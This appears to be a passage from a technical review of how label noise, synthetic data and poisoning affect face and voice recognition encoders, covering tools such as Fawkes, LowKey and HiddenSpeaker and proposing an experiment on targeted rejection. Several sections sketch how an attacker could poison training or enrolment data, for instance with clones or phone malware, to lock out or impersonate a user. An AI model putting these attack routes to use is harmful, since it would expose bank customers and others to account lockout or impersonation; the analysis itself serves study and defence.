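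None of these experiments directly measures an attack on one person. Where the researchers added noise themselves, they spread it at random, which is still common practice. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026), for example, flips between 2% and 40% of labels uniformly. An attacker would concentrate the errors on one person. The average person in MS1MV3 has 55 photos, so 14 added photos of an attacker would make up 20% of the victim's images but less than 0.0003% of the collection. An average over thousands of other people would hide whether the attack had worked.

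### How noise-tolerant losses work, and where they fail

Several methods try to limit the influence of wrong labels during training. One of the simpler ones, used in *Noise-Tolerant Paradigm for Training Face Recognition CNNs* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), weights each sample by how likely its label is to be right, based on the angle between the sample and the centre for its labelled identity. This requires a reasonably good model to begin with, because a poor one cannot distinguish a wrong label from an unusual photo.

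Sub-center ArcFace gives each person several centres, normally three. An image has to be close to only one of them, so its angle to person j becomes

θ_j = arccos(max_k W_jk · x)

where x is the image's embedding and W_jk is the k-th centre of person j, both of length 1. Most of a person's clean photos gather around one dominant centre. Wrong photos can settle around another, where they no longer drag the main group out of place. Once the model is good enough, the developer discards the minor centres, removes photos more than 75 degrees from the dominant one, and trains a new model from scratch.

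When trained on the uncleaned MS-Celeb-1M, where about half the photos may be wrong, plain ArcFace rejected 9.7% of genuine comparisons. Using three centres reduced that to 6.3%, and removing the suspect photos and retraining reduced it to 4.1%, close to the 3.5% that plain ArcFace achieved on the cleaned collection. The weighting method of Hu and colleagues gave 6.4% in the same test, so most of the advantage over it came from removing photos, not from the extra centres.

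The extra centres made results worse when labels were flipped, as the table shows. Every other person in the set also has three centres, and the loss pushes an image away from the closest of them. A mislabelled photo of someone in the set is therefore likely to be very close to one of that person's centres, which makes the push away from it stronger. Removing suspect photos helped when 25% of labels were flipped, but at 50% the first model was too inaccurate to identify them reliably.

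The method can also treat varied photos of the same person as errors. With ten centres per person, rejections on the uncleaned collection rose to 32%, because the loss no longer held each person's photos together. Even with three centres, about 7% of the clean photos fell outside the dominant group. Deng and colleagues describe hard samples as faces in profile or partly covered, which are often the views a login system most needs to learn.

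Ma, Song and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *Rethinking Robust Representation Learning Under Fine-grained Noisy Faces*, that a fixed number of centres is too few when one label covers more people than there are centres, and doesn't help when one person's photos appear under several labels. Their method adds centres when photos sit far from the existing ones, drops centres whose photos don't form a tight group, and merges those that are nearly identical. It also stops pushing an image away from another person's centre if the two are suspiciously similar. That would reduce the harm from a clone under the wrong name, but an attacker might exploit the merging step by supplying blended faces that link his photos to the victim's.

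More recent methods also try to repair labels. *RepFace* (2024) gradually replaces labels suspected of being flipped, mixing the original with the corrected one so that a mistaken correction does less harm. Losses without a centre for each person save memory on very large collections but have had more trouble with heavy noise. *Enhancing Sample Utilization in Noise-Robust Deep Metric Learning With Subgroup-Based Positive-Pair Selection* (2025) reports that its remedy let one such method do better on the uncleaned MS-Celeb-1M than that method had on clean data.

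All of these defences look for samples that don't fit, and they were built to catch accidental errors. An attacker can choose a lookalike, or a clone altered only slightly towards his own face, which stays well inside a 75-degree limit. The defences also need most of a person's photos to be genuine. If a company has only two pictures of each customer, as with stored identity checks, and one is fake, there is no genuine majority.

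### What carries over to people outside the training set

After training, the developer discards the ArcFace centres and keeps only the encoder. Poisoning can therefore affect a customer who was never in the training set only through the encoder's general mapping of faces, but that effect can be considerable. Schroff and colleagues tested their encoder on about a million images of people absent from training, and developers expect a good mapping to carry over to such people. Errors in the mapping can also carry over. IJB-C contains different people from the training set, so the rejections in the table are not confined to people whose training photos had wrong labels.

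Poisoning that pulls the embeddings of one victim and one attacker together is less likely to affect other people. It may affect those who resemble either of them, but a customer who resembles neither should see little change. Against such a customer, the attacker's best option is to make the encoder give his own face or voice an unusual embedding, since he can add himself to the training data even when he cannot add the customer. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker who labels his recordings with the names of many random speakers could give his voice an embedding close to all of theirs, like a master key.

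Geometry limits how many people the attacker can pass as. If k people's embeddings are at right angles to each other, a single embedding can have a similarity of at most 1/√k with all of them at once. That is 0.71 for two people, 0.58 for three and 0.10 for a hundred, so at a threshold of 0.60 the attacker could pass as two of them at most. To pass as many, he would have to make the encoder place different people's embeddings closer together, which would also raise the scores of ordinary strangers and show up in a general test.

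A trigger avoids part of this difficulty because the encoder has to recognise a pattern rather than a particular person. Le Roux and colleagues describe such a backdoor as reserving a region of the embedding space where the encoder places any face wearing the pattern, including faces it never saw in training.

The label-noise figures above all come from face recognition. The same arithmetic applies to voice encoders trained with these losses, but the amount of damage may differ because recordings vary in different ways than photographs do.

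## What synthetic training data does to recognition of real people when no one is attacking

Some developers train encoders on synthetic faces and voices to avoid using photos of people who never gave consent, or to add kinds of samples that a real collection lacks. These experiments are useful for understanding poisoning because they show whether synthetic samples make an encoder worse at recognising real people even when nobody chose the samples to cause harm or put a victim's name on the wrong face.

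### How developers make synthetic faces and test the result

*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 synthetic face datasets and sorted their generators into three types. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to make faces and a second to tell them from real ones, so that each improves the other. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. The third type renders a 3D model of a head and adds hair, clothing and lighting.

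A training set needs many identities and several different pictures of each, so most methods choose the identities first and then vary the pictures. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *HyperFace*, do this with the embeddings of an existing encoder. They generate 10,000 random faces, compute their embeddings x₁, x₂, … and then move these apart by solving

max min d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j, with every ‖xᵢ‖ = 1

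where d is the cosine distance. The solution makes the two most similar identities as different as possible. Many points in the embedding space don't correspond to any plausible face, so a penalty keeps each identity close to the embedding of some generated face. A diffusion model then draws 64 pictures per identity. It starts from slightly different versions of the embedding each time, so the pictures vary.

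A synthetic dataset is still based on real people. HyperFace uses an encoder and an image generator that were both trained on photos from the web. Even DigiFace-1M, a rendered dataset from Microsoft, started from scans of 511 volunteers.

Researchers test a synthetic dataset by training a new encoder on it and then using the encoder to classify pairs of real photos as the same person or different people. The usual tests contain 6,000 or 7,000 pairs, half of which show the same person. LFW uses ordinary press photos, while other tests pair photos taken years apart or a frontal view with a profile. Accuracy is the share of pairs the encoder classifies correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

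### Mixing real and synthetic faces

*The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues, 2024) compared two collections of real faces with three synthetic ones. CASIA-WebFace holds half a million photos of about 10,500 celebrities, and BUPT-Balancedface holds equal numbers of people from four ethnic groups. The researchers first trained an encoder on 5,000 identities from each source. They then trained on 10,000 identities, half of them real people from BUPT-Balancedface in the synthetic cases. The table gives the average accuracy on six tests with real photos.

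| Source | 5,000 identities from this source | 10,000 identities |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 93.28% | 95.37%, all from this source |
| BUPT-Balancedface (real) | 80.59% | 83.42%, all from this source |
| DCFace (diffusion) | 88.50% | 91.52%, half BUPT |
| IDiff-Face (diffusion) | 85.63% | 89.86%, half BUPT |
| GAN-Control (GAN) | 73.65% | 86.79%, half BUPT |

With 5,000 identities, the best synthetic set, DCFace, trailed the best real set, CASIA-WebFace, by 4.78 percentage points. (Atzori and colleagues give the gap as 5.40%, relative to the synthetic result.) The two real sets were 12.69 points apart, so the choice of real set made more difference than the choice between the best real and best synthetic sets. DCFace beat the other real set, BUPT-Balancedface, by almost eight points. Part of that lead may come from CASIA-WebFace, because DCFace's generator was trained on its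 photos.

Models trained on any of the three mixtures were more accurate than a model trained on the same number of real people from BUPT-Balancedface. Synthetic faces can therefore make up half of the identities without reducing average accuracy, at least when the real half is weak training data. Atzori and colleagues did not mix synthetic faces into CASIA-WebFace, which gave higher accuracy to begin with. Teams in the FRCSyn competition could use CASIA-WebFace. In a later review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that mixtures of real and synthetic data gave the best results in the competition's first edition.

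The GAN-Control encoder scored 86.96% on LFW but only 59.56%, not far above guessing, on pairs of photos taken 30 years apart. Random changes to the training pictures, such as flips and colour shifts, raised the 30-year score to 79.03%. Adding the real faces instead raised it to 82.93%.

### Do synthetic faces now rival real ones?

Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that encoders trained on two synthetic datasets, VariFace and VIGFace, have outperformed one trained on CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces. The figures below are averages over five tests, and most were reported by the makers of each dataset.

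| Training set | Images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 0.49 million | 94.70% |
| VariFace | 0.5 million | 94.11% |
| VariFace | 6 million | 95.67% |
| VIGFace | 0.5 million | 92.56% |
| VIGFace | 6 million | 94.91% |

Both synthetic sets needed about 12 times as many images as CASIA-WebFace to beat it. At equal size, none of the synthetic sets in the review beat CASIA-WebFace, though VariFace came within 0.6 points. CASIA-WebFace is a small collection from 2014. On the three tests for which the review compares larger real collections, an encoder trained on the 5.2 million photos of MS1MV3 reached 98.87%, while one trained on 6 million VariFace images reached 97.22%, making about two and a half times as many errors.

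Average accuracy is also a poor guide to an encoder's performance in a login system. It counts false acceptances and false rejections equally, at whatever threshold gives the fewest total errors. If an encoder with 95% accuracy makes both errors equally often, it accepts 5% of strangers, which is 500 times the NIST maximum of one in 10,000. These tests are also too small to check whether an encoder meets that limit. With 3,000 pairs of different people, an encoder exactly at the limit would make 0.3 false acceptances on average, so a result of zero would be weak evidence that an encoder meets it.

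The larger IJB-B and IJB-C collections allow a stricter check. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) follows the usual practice of testing on both at a limit of one false acceptance in 10,000. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, Vec2Face's developers reported that their GAN-based synthetic dataset beat CASIA-WebFace on both collections with the same number of identities. At that size, however, Vec2Face has lower average accuracy than CASIA-WebFace (92.00% against 94.70%) and trails it by more than six points on profile views. Strict tests can therefore favour a different dataset than average accuracy does, in this case the synthetic one.

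That supports the claim, but only for one dataset compared with a small real collection. The main results for VariFace and VIGFace are accuracies, which don't show how a model trained on either would perform at a login threshold. Borsukiewicz and colleagues themselves criticise the field for ranking datasets by accuracy and call for using the false match and false non-match rates from the ISO/IEC standard.

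In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz and Lunghi (2026) also describe synthetic training sets as rivalling real photographs. They tested whether synthetic faces can replace the test photos too, by running 24 trained encoders on 12 synthetic datasets and seven real tests. Results on the two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, agreed with results on the real tests about as well as the real tests' results agreed with each other.

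Such agreement helps a developer choose between encoders, but an operator also has to set a threshold. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) points out that scores differ between synthetic and real faces even when the ranking of encoders is right. If two strangers' faces score lower in synthetic pictures than in real photos, a threshold set on the synthetic ones would let too many real strangers in.

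### Variety and consistent identities

Boutros, Struc and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, warn that an encoder trained on too little variety rejects more genuine users. But if a generator varies the pictures too much, they no longer show the same person, so their shared label is wrong.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured both properties with an encoder trained on real photos. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. It measures how clearly the identities in the dataset differ from each other. The last column gives results for a different encoder, trained on a version of the dataset with roughly half a million images and tested on real faces.

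| Dataset | Average similarity within an identity | Equal error rate within the dataset | Accuracy after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digi2Real | 0.64 | 1.1% | 88.1% |
| HyperFace | 0.64 | 0.7% | 89.5% |
| MorphFace | 0.44 | 2.5% | 93.3% |
| CemiFace | 0.30 | 7.3% | 92.3% |
| Langevin-DisCo | 0.20 | 22.6% | 85.2% |
| SynFace | 0.20 | 34.3% | 67.9% |

HyperFace has the most clearly separated identities but performs worse than two sets with more varied pictures. Langevin-DisCo and SynFace, by contrast, contain many pictures that resemble another identity more than their own. SynFace has 10,000 identity labels, but its type of generator can reportedly produce no more than about 500 distinct people, so many labels must share a face.

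Moderate similarity doesn't guarantee a good result. IDNet, with an average similarity of 0.34, reaches only 79.1% accuracy. Realism may matter too. DigiFace-1M has well-separated identities, with an equal error rate of 3.9%, but its rendered faces look unnatural and the encoder reaches 83.5%. Testing on similar synthetic faces can also be very misleading. SynFace reported 99.98% accuracy on a synthetic copy of LFW, but later researchers measured between 84% and 87% on the real one.

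These datasets differ in many ways at once, so the table cannot isolate the effect of variety. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel come closer by changing one setting of HyperFace at a time. Increasing the noise added to each identity's embedding from zero to 0.02 raised average accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7%. Most of the gain came from the two tests with age gaps, and accuracy on LFW fell very slightly. Going from 32 to 128 pictures per identity raised the average by less than 0.4 points, and 64 pictures worked slightly better than 128. Using five times as many identities raised the average by 1.7 points.

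### Synthetic faces that resemble real people

A generator trained on real photos may reproduce a person from those photos. The resulting picture then shows a real person under an invented name.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested whether synthetic pictures that closely resemble real photos affect accuracy. They compared every HyperFace picture with every photo in a real collection, removed the synthetic pictures in the 200 most similar pairs and trained a new encoder. They did this separately for CASIA-WebFace and for FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photos from Flickr. Average accuracy was 89.88% before any removal, 89.85% after the removal based on CASIA-WebFace and 89.74% after the one based on FFHQ.

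The test is weak evidence that resemblance is harmless. It removed at most 200 of 640,000 pictures (0.03%) and left in the other pictures of the same invented identities. It also measured only average accuracy, which would barely change if one person were harmed.

### Synthetic speech

Voice systems have trouble with emotional speech because people mostly enrol in a neutral tone. Koditala, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Speaker Verification Robustness with Synthetic Emotional Utterances*, tried to fix this by converting neutral recordings into angry ones. Their generator changes the pitch and timbre, then converts the result back to neutral. Training penalises any difference from the original, which encourages the generator to keep the words and the speaker's voice.

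The researchers trained an encoder on 50 real neutral recordings from each of 192 speakers, then repeated the training with 10, 20 or 50 synthetic angry recordings added per speaker. They tested each version on real speech from other people. Amazon's rules kept them from publishing the actual error rates, so the table shows relative changes in the equal error rate. A plus sign means more errors. If the rate for neutral speech had been 4.00%, the largest increase in the first row would have raised it to 4.15%.

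| Test speech | 10 added | 20 added | 50 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.28% | +0.65% | +3.77% |
| Angry | +7.58% | −2.69% | −21.61% |
| All speech | −0.74% | +0.14% | +1.74% |

Errors on neutral speech grew with every addition. Recognition of angry speech got worse with the smallest addition but improved a great deal once half of the training recordings were synthetic. The test included only 494 angry recordings out of nearly 56,000, so chance may explain some of that reversal. Neutral speech made up 91% of the test, which is why the overall result was worse with 50 additions despite the large gain for angry speech.

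Synthetic happy speech did not involve the same trade-off. With 20 such recordings per speaker, errors fell by 2.02% on neutral speech and 7.02% on angry speech but did not change on happy speech. Matching the emotion of the training samples to the emotion at login is therefore too simple a rule. Koditala and colleagues also found that the converted angry recordings were closer to the speaker's neutral voice than real angry speech was. They took this as a sign that the conversion preserved the speaker's voice, but it could also mean that the synthetic anger was milder than real anger.

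Synthetic recordings had a similarly mixed effect in work on children, whose voices change quickly as they grow. In *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025) converted each child's recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and used a pretrained network to turn the spectrogram back into sound. The copy has the same words and almost the same voice. They assumed the copy keeps the speaker's identity but may lose some signs of age.

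Adding these copies to the model's training data lowered its average equal error rate from 31.2% to 28.4% on recordings made one to three years apart. On recordings from the same school year, the rate rose in seven of eleven age groups in one dataset, fell in three and stayed the same in one. It rose from 10.35% to 12.1% among first graders and from 1.7% to 2.65% among ninth graders. One possible reason is that signs of age change over the years but help to tell children apart within a single year.

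All 11 groups still had fewer errors than with the baseline model, because other changes to the training reduced errors more than the copies increased them. The evidence on ageing is also limited, since those recordings came from only eight children.

The amount of real data mattered as well. Shetty and colleagues got the results above with 24 hours of real speech from 866 children. When they trained on only 2.65 hours from 120 children, the copies reduced same-year errors too, from 11.58% to 8.71%. With so little real speech, the extra recordings seem to have helped more than the copies' loss of detail hurt.

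Both studies added synthetic speech to real speech from the same people. *SynVox2* (2023) instead describes a synthetic version of all of VoxCeleb2, which is no longer available from its official website. The synthetic version is meant to hide the original speakers while remaining useful for training. This is harder than changing a tone of voice, because all the recordings of one speaker must be given the same new voice for the label to stay correct. The results for angry speech and for children do not show how well an encoder would learn from such a collection alone.

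### How a better average can hide a loss

An average over users changes by

Δ = p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + …

where p₁ is the share of users in the first group and Δ₁ is the change in that group's accuracy. If 95% of users gain one percentage point and 5% lose ten, the average still rises by 0.45 points.

In an experiment by Atzori and colleagues, replacing half of the people in BUPT-Balancedface with synthetic faces from GAN-Control raised average accuracy on six general tests from 83.42% to 86.79%. But on a separate test split by ethnic group, accuracy for Indian faces fell from 79.15% to 77.50%. That drop is small enough that it might not recur in another training run.

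Training on DCFace alone instead of BUPT-Balancedface produced a larger difference, although both sets had equal numbers of people from each group. Errors fell from 24.6% to 17.8% for white faces but only from 31.9% to 30.0% for African faces. The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's therefore rose from 1.30 to 1.69. The published ratios, 1.10 and 1.17, match a ratio of accuracies, which makes the gap look smaller.

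The usual tests can also leave out a group entirely. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) reports that encoders trained on real photos did better than guessing at telling identical twins apart, but only one of 11 synthetic datasets produced an encoder that did. The suspected cause is that generators treat identities as distinct only if their embeddings are far apart, so the training data contains no relatives who look very similar. In a login system, this weakness could let one twin into the other's account even if the system's average accuracy were excellent.

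An equal error rate can also hide a loss because researchers usually choose a new threshold for each group they test. With 10 synthetic angry recordings per speaker, the overall rate in the study by Koditala and colleagues improved even though the rates for neutral and angry speech both got worse. Pooling the scores had changed the threshold at which the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. An operator normally sets one threshold for all users, so a group whose genuine scores fall below it will be rejected more often, even if that group would have a low error rate at its own threshold.

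## How poisoned photos and recordings make a model reject the real person

Most experiments in which poisoned data stops a system from recognising someone come from research on privacy tools. Some companies collect photos from the web to identify people without their consent. In response, researchers built tools that alter a person's photos before she publishes them, so that a system built on those photos fails to match her unaltered face. She poisons her own data because she wants to go unrecognised, but the same failure in a bank's system would lock a customer out of an account.

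### Fawkes and the trained classifier

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe a tool that works in four steps for a user called Alice:

1. The tool picks a person from a public face collection whose embeddings are very different from Alice's.
2. It pairs each of Alice's photos with a photo of that person and searches for small pixel changes that move the embedding of Alice's photo towards the other one.
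3. Alice publishes the altered photos, and a company collects them under her name.
4. The company trains a classifier, which learns to associate Alice's name with the wrong region of the embedding space. When a street camera later photographs her, her embedding falls outside that region and the classifier gives her someone else's name.

The search in the second step solves

min_δ d(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

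where x is Alice's photo, x_T is the other person's photo, δ is the alteration, Φ is an encoder, d is the distance between embeddings, and ρ limits how visible the alteration may be.

In most of the tests, the company froze the encoder and trained only a classifier on top of it, with one output per person. Shan and colleagues counted a success whenever the system failed to identify an unaltered photo of the user. They reported 100% success when Alice and the company used the same encoder. With different encoders, they reported at least 95% after training Alice's encoder to be less sensitive to small pixel changes. They also uploaded 50 altered photos of one of the researchers to services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, and none of the three recognised the researcher in 32 unaltered photos. Without that extra training, the success rate was 34% against Amazon and zero against Face++.

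In one test, Shan and colleagues trained a whole model from scratch, including the encoder, on photos of 10,575 people. One person's photos were altered, and the model misidentified that person every time. This shows that altered photos can make a classifier misidentify one person, but a login system discards the classifier's output and compares embeddings instead.

Fawkes depended on Alice's control over her photos. When more than 15% of the training photos of her were unaltered, its success rate fell below 39%. Shan and colleagues proposed adding a second account, filled with photos of a friend or with generated faces. Fawkes alters these pictures so that their embeddings are close to those of Alice's real face, and the classifier learns to give that region the second account's name. This kept the success rate above 87% as long as less than 31% of Alice's own photos were unaltered. An attacker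 could use generated faces in the same way against someone who wants to be recognised, if the system uses this kind of classifier.

### LowKey and the stored gallery

Large face search services usually store a gallery of named photos, compute an embedding for each, and return the closest matches to a new photo, without training on each person. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) is designed for this kind of system. It poisons the stored references and leaves the encoder unchanged.

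LowKey doesn't move a photo towards a particular person. It moves the embedding as far as possible from that of the original. Leaving out some details, it looks for the altered photo x′ that maximises

Σ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² − α·V(x, x′)

The sum runs over four encoders fᵢ, because an alteration that works on several known encoders is more likely to work on an unknown one. A finds and aligns the face, V measures the visible difference, and α sets how much that difference counts. The tool also repeats the calculation on a blurred copy, so that a service can't remove the effect by smoothing the picture.

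Cherepanova and colleagues altered the gallery photos of 100 of 530 celebrities, then searched for those 100 people using unaltered photos. The table shows how often two commercial services found the right person.

| Gallery photos | Amazon, first match | Amazon, among 50 matches | Microsoft, first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
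| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did far worse in the new test than in its own tests, which used a gallery of only 50 images for the commercial services. The Amazon gallery in the new test also contained a million photos of other people. Microsoft's service updated its model on the uploaded photos, so the altered photos may have affected the model as well as the stored references.

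### Why the protection did not last

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, by Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, tested both tools against companies that adapt. The researchers used photos of 530 celebrities, putting 70% of each person's photos in a collection and keeping 30% for testing. They altered all of one celebrity's photos in the collection, computed embeddings with a ready-made encoder, and gave each test photo the name of its nearest neighbour in the collection. They repeated this for 20 celebrities and averaged the results.

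With an ordinary encoder, the system correctly identified 92% of test photos of people without protection but only 23% to 45% of photos of people who had used a tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then ran the tools on photos of 265 other celebrities. They retrained an encoder on the altered and unaltered photos for 500 short steps, giving both versions of each person's photos the same label. Afterwards, the system made no more errors on people who had used a tool than on the average person. The company didn't need to know how the tools worked inside, because anyone could download or use them.

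The researchers also compared three system designs. Classifiers trained on top of a frozen encoder were the easiest to poison, with error rates of at least 93%. Error rates were 73% to 77% when the encoder was retrained along with the classifier or when the system used nearest-neighbour matching. This difference may explain part of Fawkes's early success. Retraining with altered photos defeated the poisoning tools in all three designs.

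A company could also wait for newer encoders. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised errors on only one of the seven encoders in the test, the one it had been built to fool. An updated version caused 100% errors on its new target but failed against MagFace, an encoder published in March 2021. LowKey still worked against MagFace but failed against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, after the researchers adapted a version of it to faces. The adapted version made errors on 16% of photos of LowKey users, compared with about 8% on ordinary photos.

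A new tool could be designed to fool CLIP, but it wouldn't protect photos that a company had already collected. The company can run each new encoder on its old collection, where the alterations are fixed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues illustrated this with a user who had altered half her photos with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one. The encoder that the new version had fooled completely now had an error rate of only 6%. Even one unaltered photo greatly weakened the protection, since a nearest-neighbour search needs only one good match. Shan and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that Fawkes might not withstand future methods.

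The test used faces that were already cropped and aligned, and only one person at a time used a tool, so the exact error rates may be different in a real service. The company would still have the advantage of acting last.

### Tests on newer encoders

Many tests of altered photos still use older encoders. *AuraMask* (2026), for example, compares new photo filters with Fawkes and LowKey on ArcFace, VGGFace2 and FaceNet, encoders from 2018 or earlier.

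Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* that most published methods shrink the whole photo before giving it to the encoder, while real systems first find, align and crop the face. Cropping samples the face at another scale, which can blur away fine alterations. On 1,000 photos, a standard method prevented a match 54.8% of the time with the whole photo but only 24.3% with a realistic crop. The rate for the researchers' own, stronger method fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

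Both methods did worse on three modern encoders that they had not been designed to fool. On these encoders, switching to the realistic crop removed 90–98% of the standard method's protection and 20–69% of the stronger method's. Designing the alterations to account for the crop, as LowKey had done in 2021, increased protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on the modern encoders and a commercial system. Altered photos can therefore still defeat current encoders, but results from whole photos don't reliably show how often.

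The threshold in these tests accepts about 1% of strangers, which is 100 times more lenient than NIST's limit. A stricter threshold also rejects more genuine matches, so the same altered photos would cause more rejections in a login system. But Parlayıcı and colleagues did not train any encoder on the altered photos, so their results apply to stored references.

### FoggySight: other people's photos crowd out the real match

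Fawkes and LowKey do little to help someone if a company already has their unaltered photos. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposes that volunteers alter their own photos so that the embeddings lie close to the protected person's, then publish these decoys under their own names. A search for the protected person then returns many of the volunteers' decoys, which push the real match down the list.

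Evtimov and colleagues tested this on 19 people with 50 photos each. Pushing the real matches out of the results took the fewest decoys when the decoys were aimed at the average of the protected person's embeddings. The researchers considered two to four decoys per unaltered photo sufficient when the volunteers knew the company's encoder. Elsewhere, they say five or more are needed for the right person to come first in less than half of searches.

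Fooling an unknown system took far more effort. Getting Microsoft's service to identify the person less than 10% of the time required 36 decoys per unaltered photo and raising the limit on pixel changes from 0.04 to 0.5.

FoggySight doesn't need the protected person's consent, because volunteers can make decoys using her public photos. An attacker could use it to hide someone from a search she wants to appear in. It would not lock her out of a bank account, because decoys under other names don't change her similarity to her own template. If her score is 0.70 and a decoy scores 0.75, a search puts the decoy first, but a login with a threshold of 0.60 still accepts her.

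Decoys could affect a login if a developer also trained the encoder on them. They would then act somewhat like clones labelled as someone else, which can push a person's genuine samples apart during training. Evtimov and colleagues did not test this.

### Unlearnable photos and recordings

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, took a different approach. They add noise that makes a sample too easy to learn from. The noise δ and the model settings θ both minimise the same loss:

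min_θ (1/n) Σ min_δᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Noise added to a training picture can bring the model's loss on it close to zero, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. The model links the noise to the label and learns little about the picture itself, so it fails on new pictures without the noise. In a test with ten kinds of object, adding this noise to every training picture cut accuracy from 94.8% to 19.9%.

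Huang and colleagues also tried this on faces, adding noise to the training photos of only 50 people. The resulting model correctly classified 16% of unaltered photos of those people, compared with 86% for other people. However, its encoder remained good at verification, presumably because it had learned from everyone else's photos how to tell faces apart.

*Segue* (2023) judged such early methods impractical for protecting faces in the real world because none met all of its requirements, which included being both effective and invisible. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) revisits the problem of making the noise survive the steps that extract a face from a photo.

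For voices, Zhang and Huang (2024) simplified the method in *HiddenSpeaker*. They kept the speaker encoder fixed and optimised only the noise. Two extra penalties kept the sound close to the original and the speech easy to understand. They then added noise to all of the nearly 149,000 training recordings in VoxCeleb1, trained four kinds of encoder on them, and tested the encoders on clean speech. The table gives the equal error rates.

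| Encoder | Clean training data | Random noise | HiddenSpeaker noise | Noise made with MFA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 4.8% | 5.3% | 24.9% | 26.4% |
| DS-TDNN | 5.3% | 6.0% | 22.4% | 23.5% |
| MFA-Conformer | 5.3% | 5.9% | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| MFA-TDNN | 4.9% | 5.8% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

At an equal error rate of about 25%, the system rejects about one in four genuine attempts and accepts about one in four attempts by strangers. The last column shows that the noise also works when the developer's encoder differs from the one used to make the noise. When Zhang and Huang computed the noise from one recording per speaker and added it to all of that speaker's recordings, the equal error rate was still at least 20.0%.

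This noise damages the whole encoder rather than making it reject chosen speakers. Someone who altered only her own recordings would leave over 1,200 other speakers' recordings clean, and the face experiment suggests the encoder would still learn to recognise voices. Zhang and Huang added the noise at a fixed position in each recording and trained on that same part. Developers commonly use data augmentation, such as adding background sounds, but Zhang and Huang left this to future work. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists several methods for detecting such noise or cleaning it from data.

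There is no known test of HiddenSpeaker on speaker encoders from 2025 or 2026. *SafeSpeech* (2025) applies a related method to recordings to stop speech generators from learning a voice. If it works, it would make a person's voice harder to clone, but it would not make a login system reject her.

### What a hostile attacker could use

An attacker who wants a system to reject a legitimate user could borrow each of these methods, but would need different kinds of access.

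| Method | What it changes | What the attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | A classifier trained on the user's photos | Control of nearly all her training photos |
| LowKey | Her stored reference photos | Control of her enrolment photos |
| FoggySight | The order of results in a search | Many decoys and a system that searches a database |
| HiddenSpeaker | The shared encoder | Control of most or all of the training recordings |

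The attacker's biggest obstacle is getting control of the samples. People who use privacy tools can alter every photo they publish, but a bank customer usually enrols by taking a new photo in the bank's app. To use a privacy tool such as LowKey against her, an attacker would have to alter that photo before the system turns it into a template, for example with malicious software on her phone.

The number of samples he must alter depends on how the system stores them. A system that keeps each sample separately and accepts the best match will recognise her from one clean sample. One that averages them may not. Suppose all her clean embeddings are identical and all the altered ones point in one direction at right angles to them. If c of n enrolment samples are clean, a new clean sample's similarity to the template is

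c / √(c² + (n − c)²)

With four samples, the similarity is 0.95 if one is altered, 0.71 if two are, and 0.32 if three are. At a threshold of 0.60, the attacker would need to alter three of the four.

An attacker has one advantage over users of privacy tools, because he may need to lock a bank's customer out for only an afternoon, while their protection must hold for years against every future encoder. But the customer will complain and can enrol again with clean samples, which helps unless the encoder itself is poisoned. A company that searches for people against their will gets no such help from them.

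### The missing experiment

No experiment has turned up that directly measures whether deepfakes or cloned voices of a particular user in an encoder's training data make the finished system reject her more often. The closest are Shan and colleagues' experiment with training from scratch and Huang and colleagues' test with 50 people. Both used altered real photos and measured how often a classifier named the right person, not the false rejection rate.

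A direct experiment could start with a large training set of real people and choose 50 of them as targets. The researchers would keep some genuine samples of each target out of training, for enrolment and login attempts. They would then train encoders on several versions of the data:

- the original data
- the same data with clones of the targets labelled as other people
- the same data with face swaps or cloned voices of other people labelled as the targets
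- the same data with correctly labelled clones of the targets
- the same data with ordinary samples of other people labelled as the targets, to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of synthetic samples

Each version would need several training runs, because results vary by chance from one run to the next. The researchers would enrol every user with genuine samples, set the threshold to accept one stranger in 10,000, and count rejected genuine attempts. The harm specific to the targets is

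(T_poisoned − T_clean) − (O_poisoned − O_clean)

where T is the false rejection rate of the targets and O is that of similar people who were not targeted. If the targets' rate rose from 4% to 14% while everyone else's rose from 4% to 5%, the specific harm would be 9 percentage points. In a system with 10,000 users, the overall rate would be 5.05%, barely above the 5% for everyone else, so it would not reveal the harm to the 50 targets.

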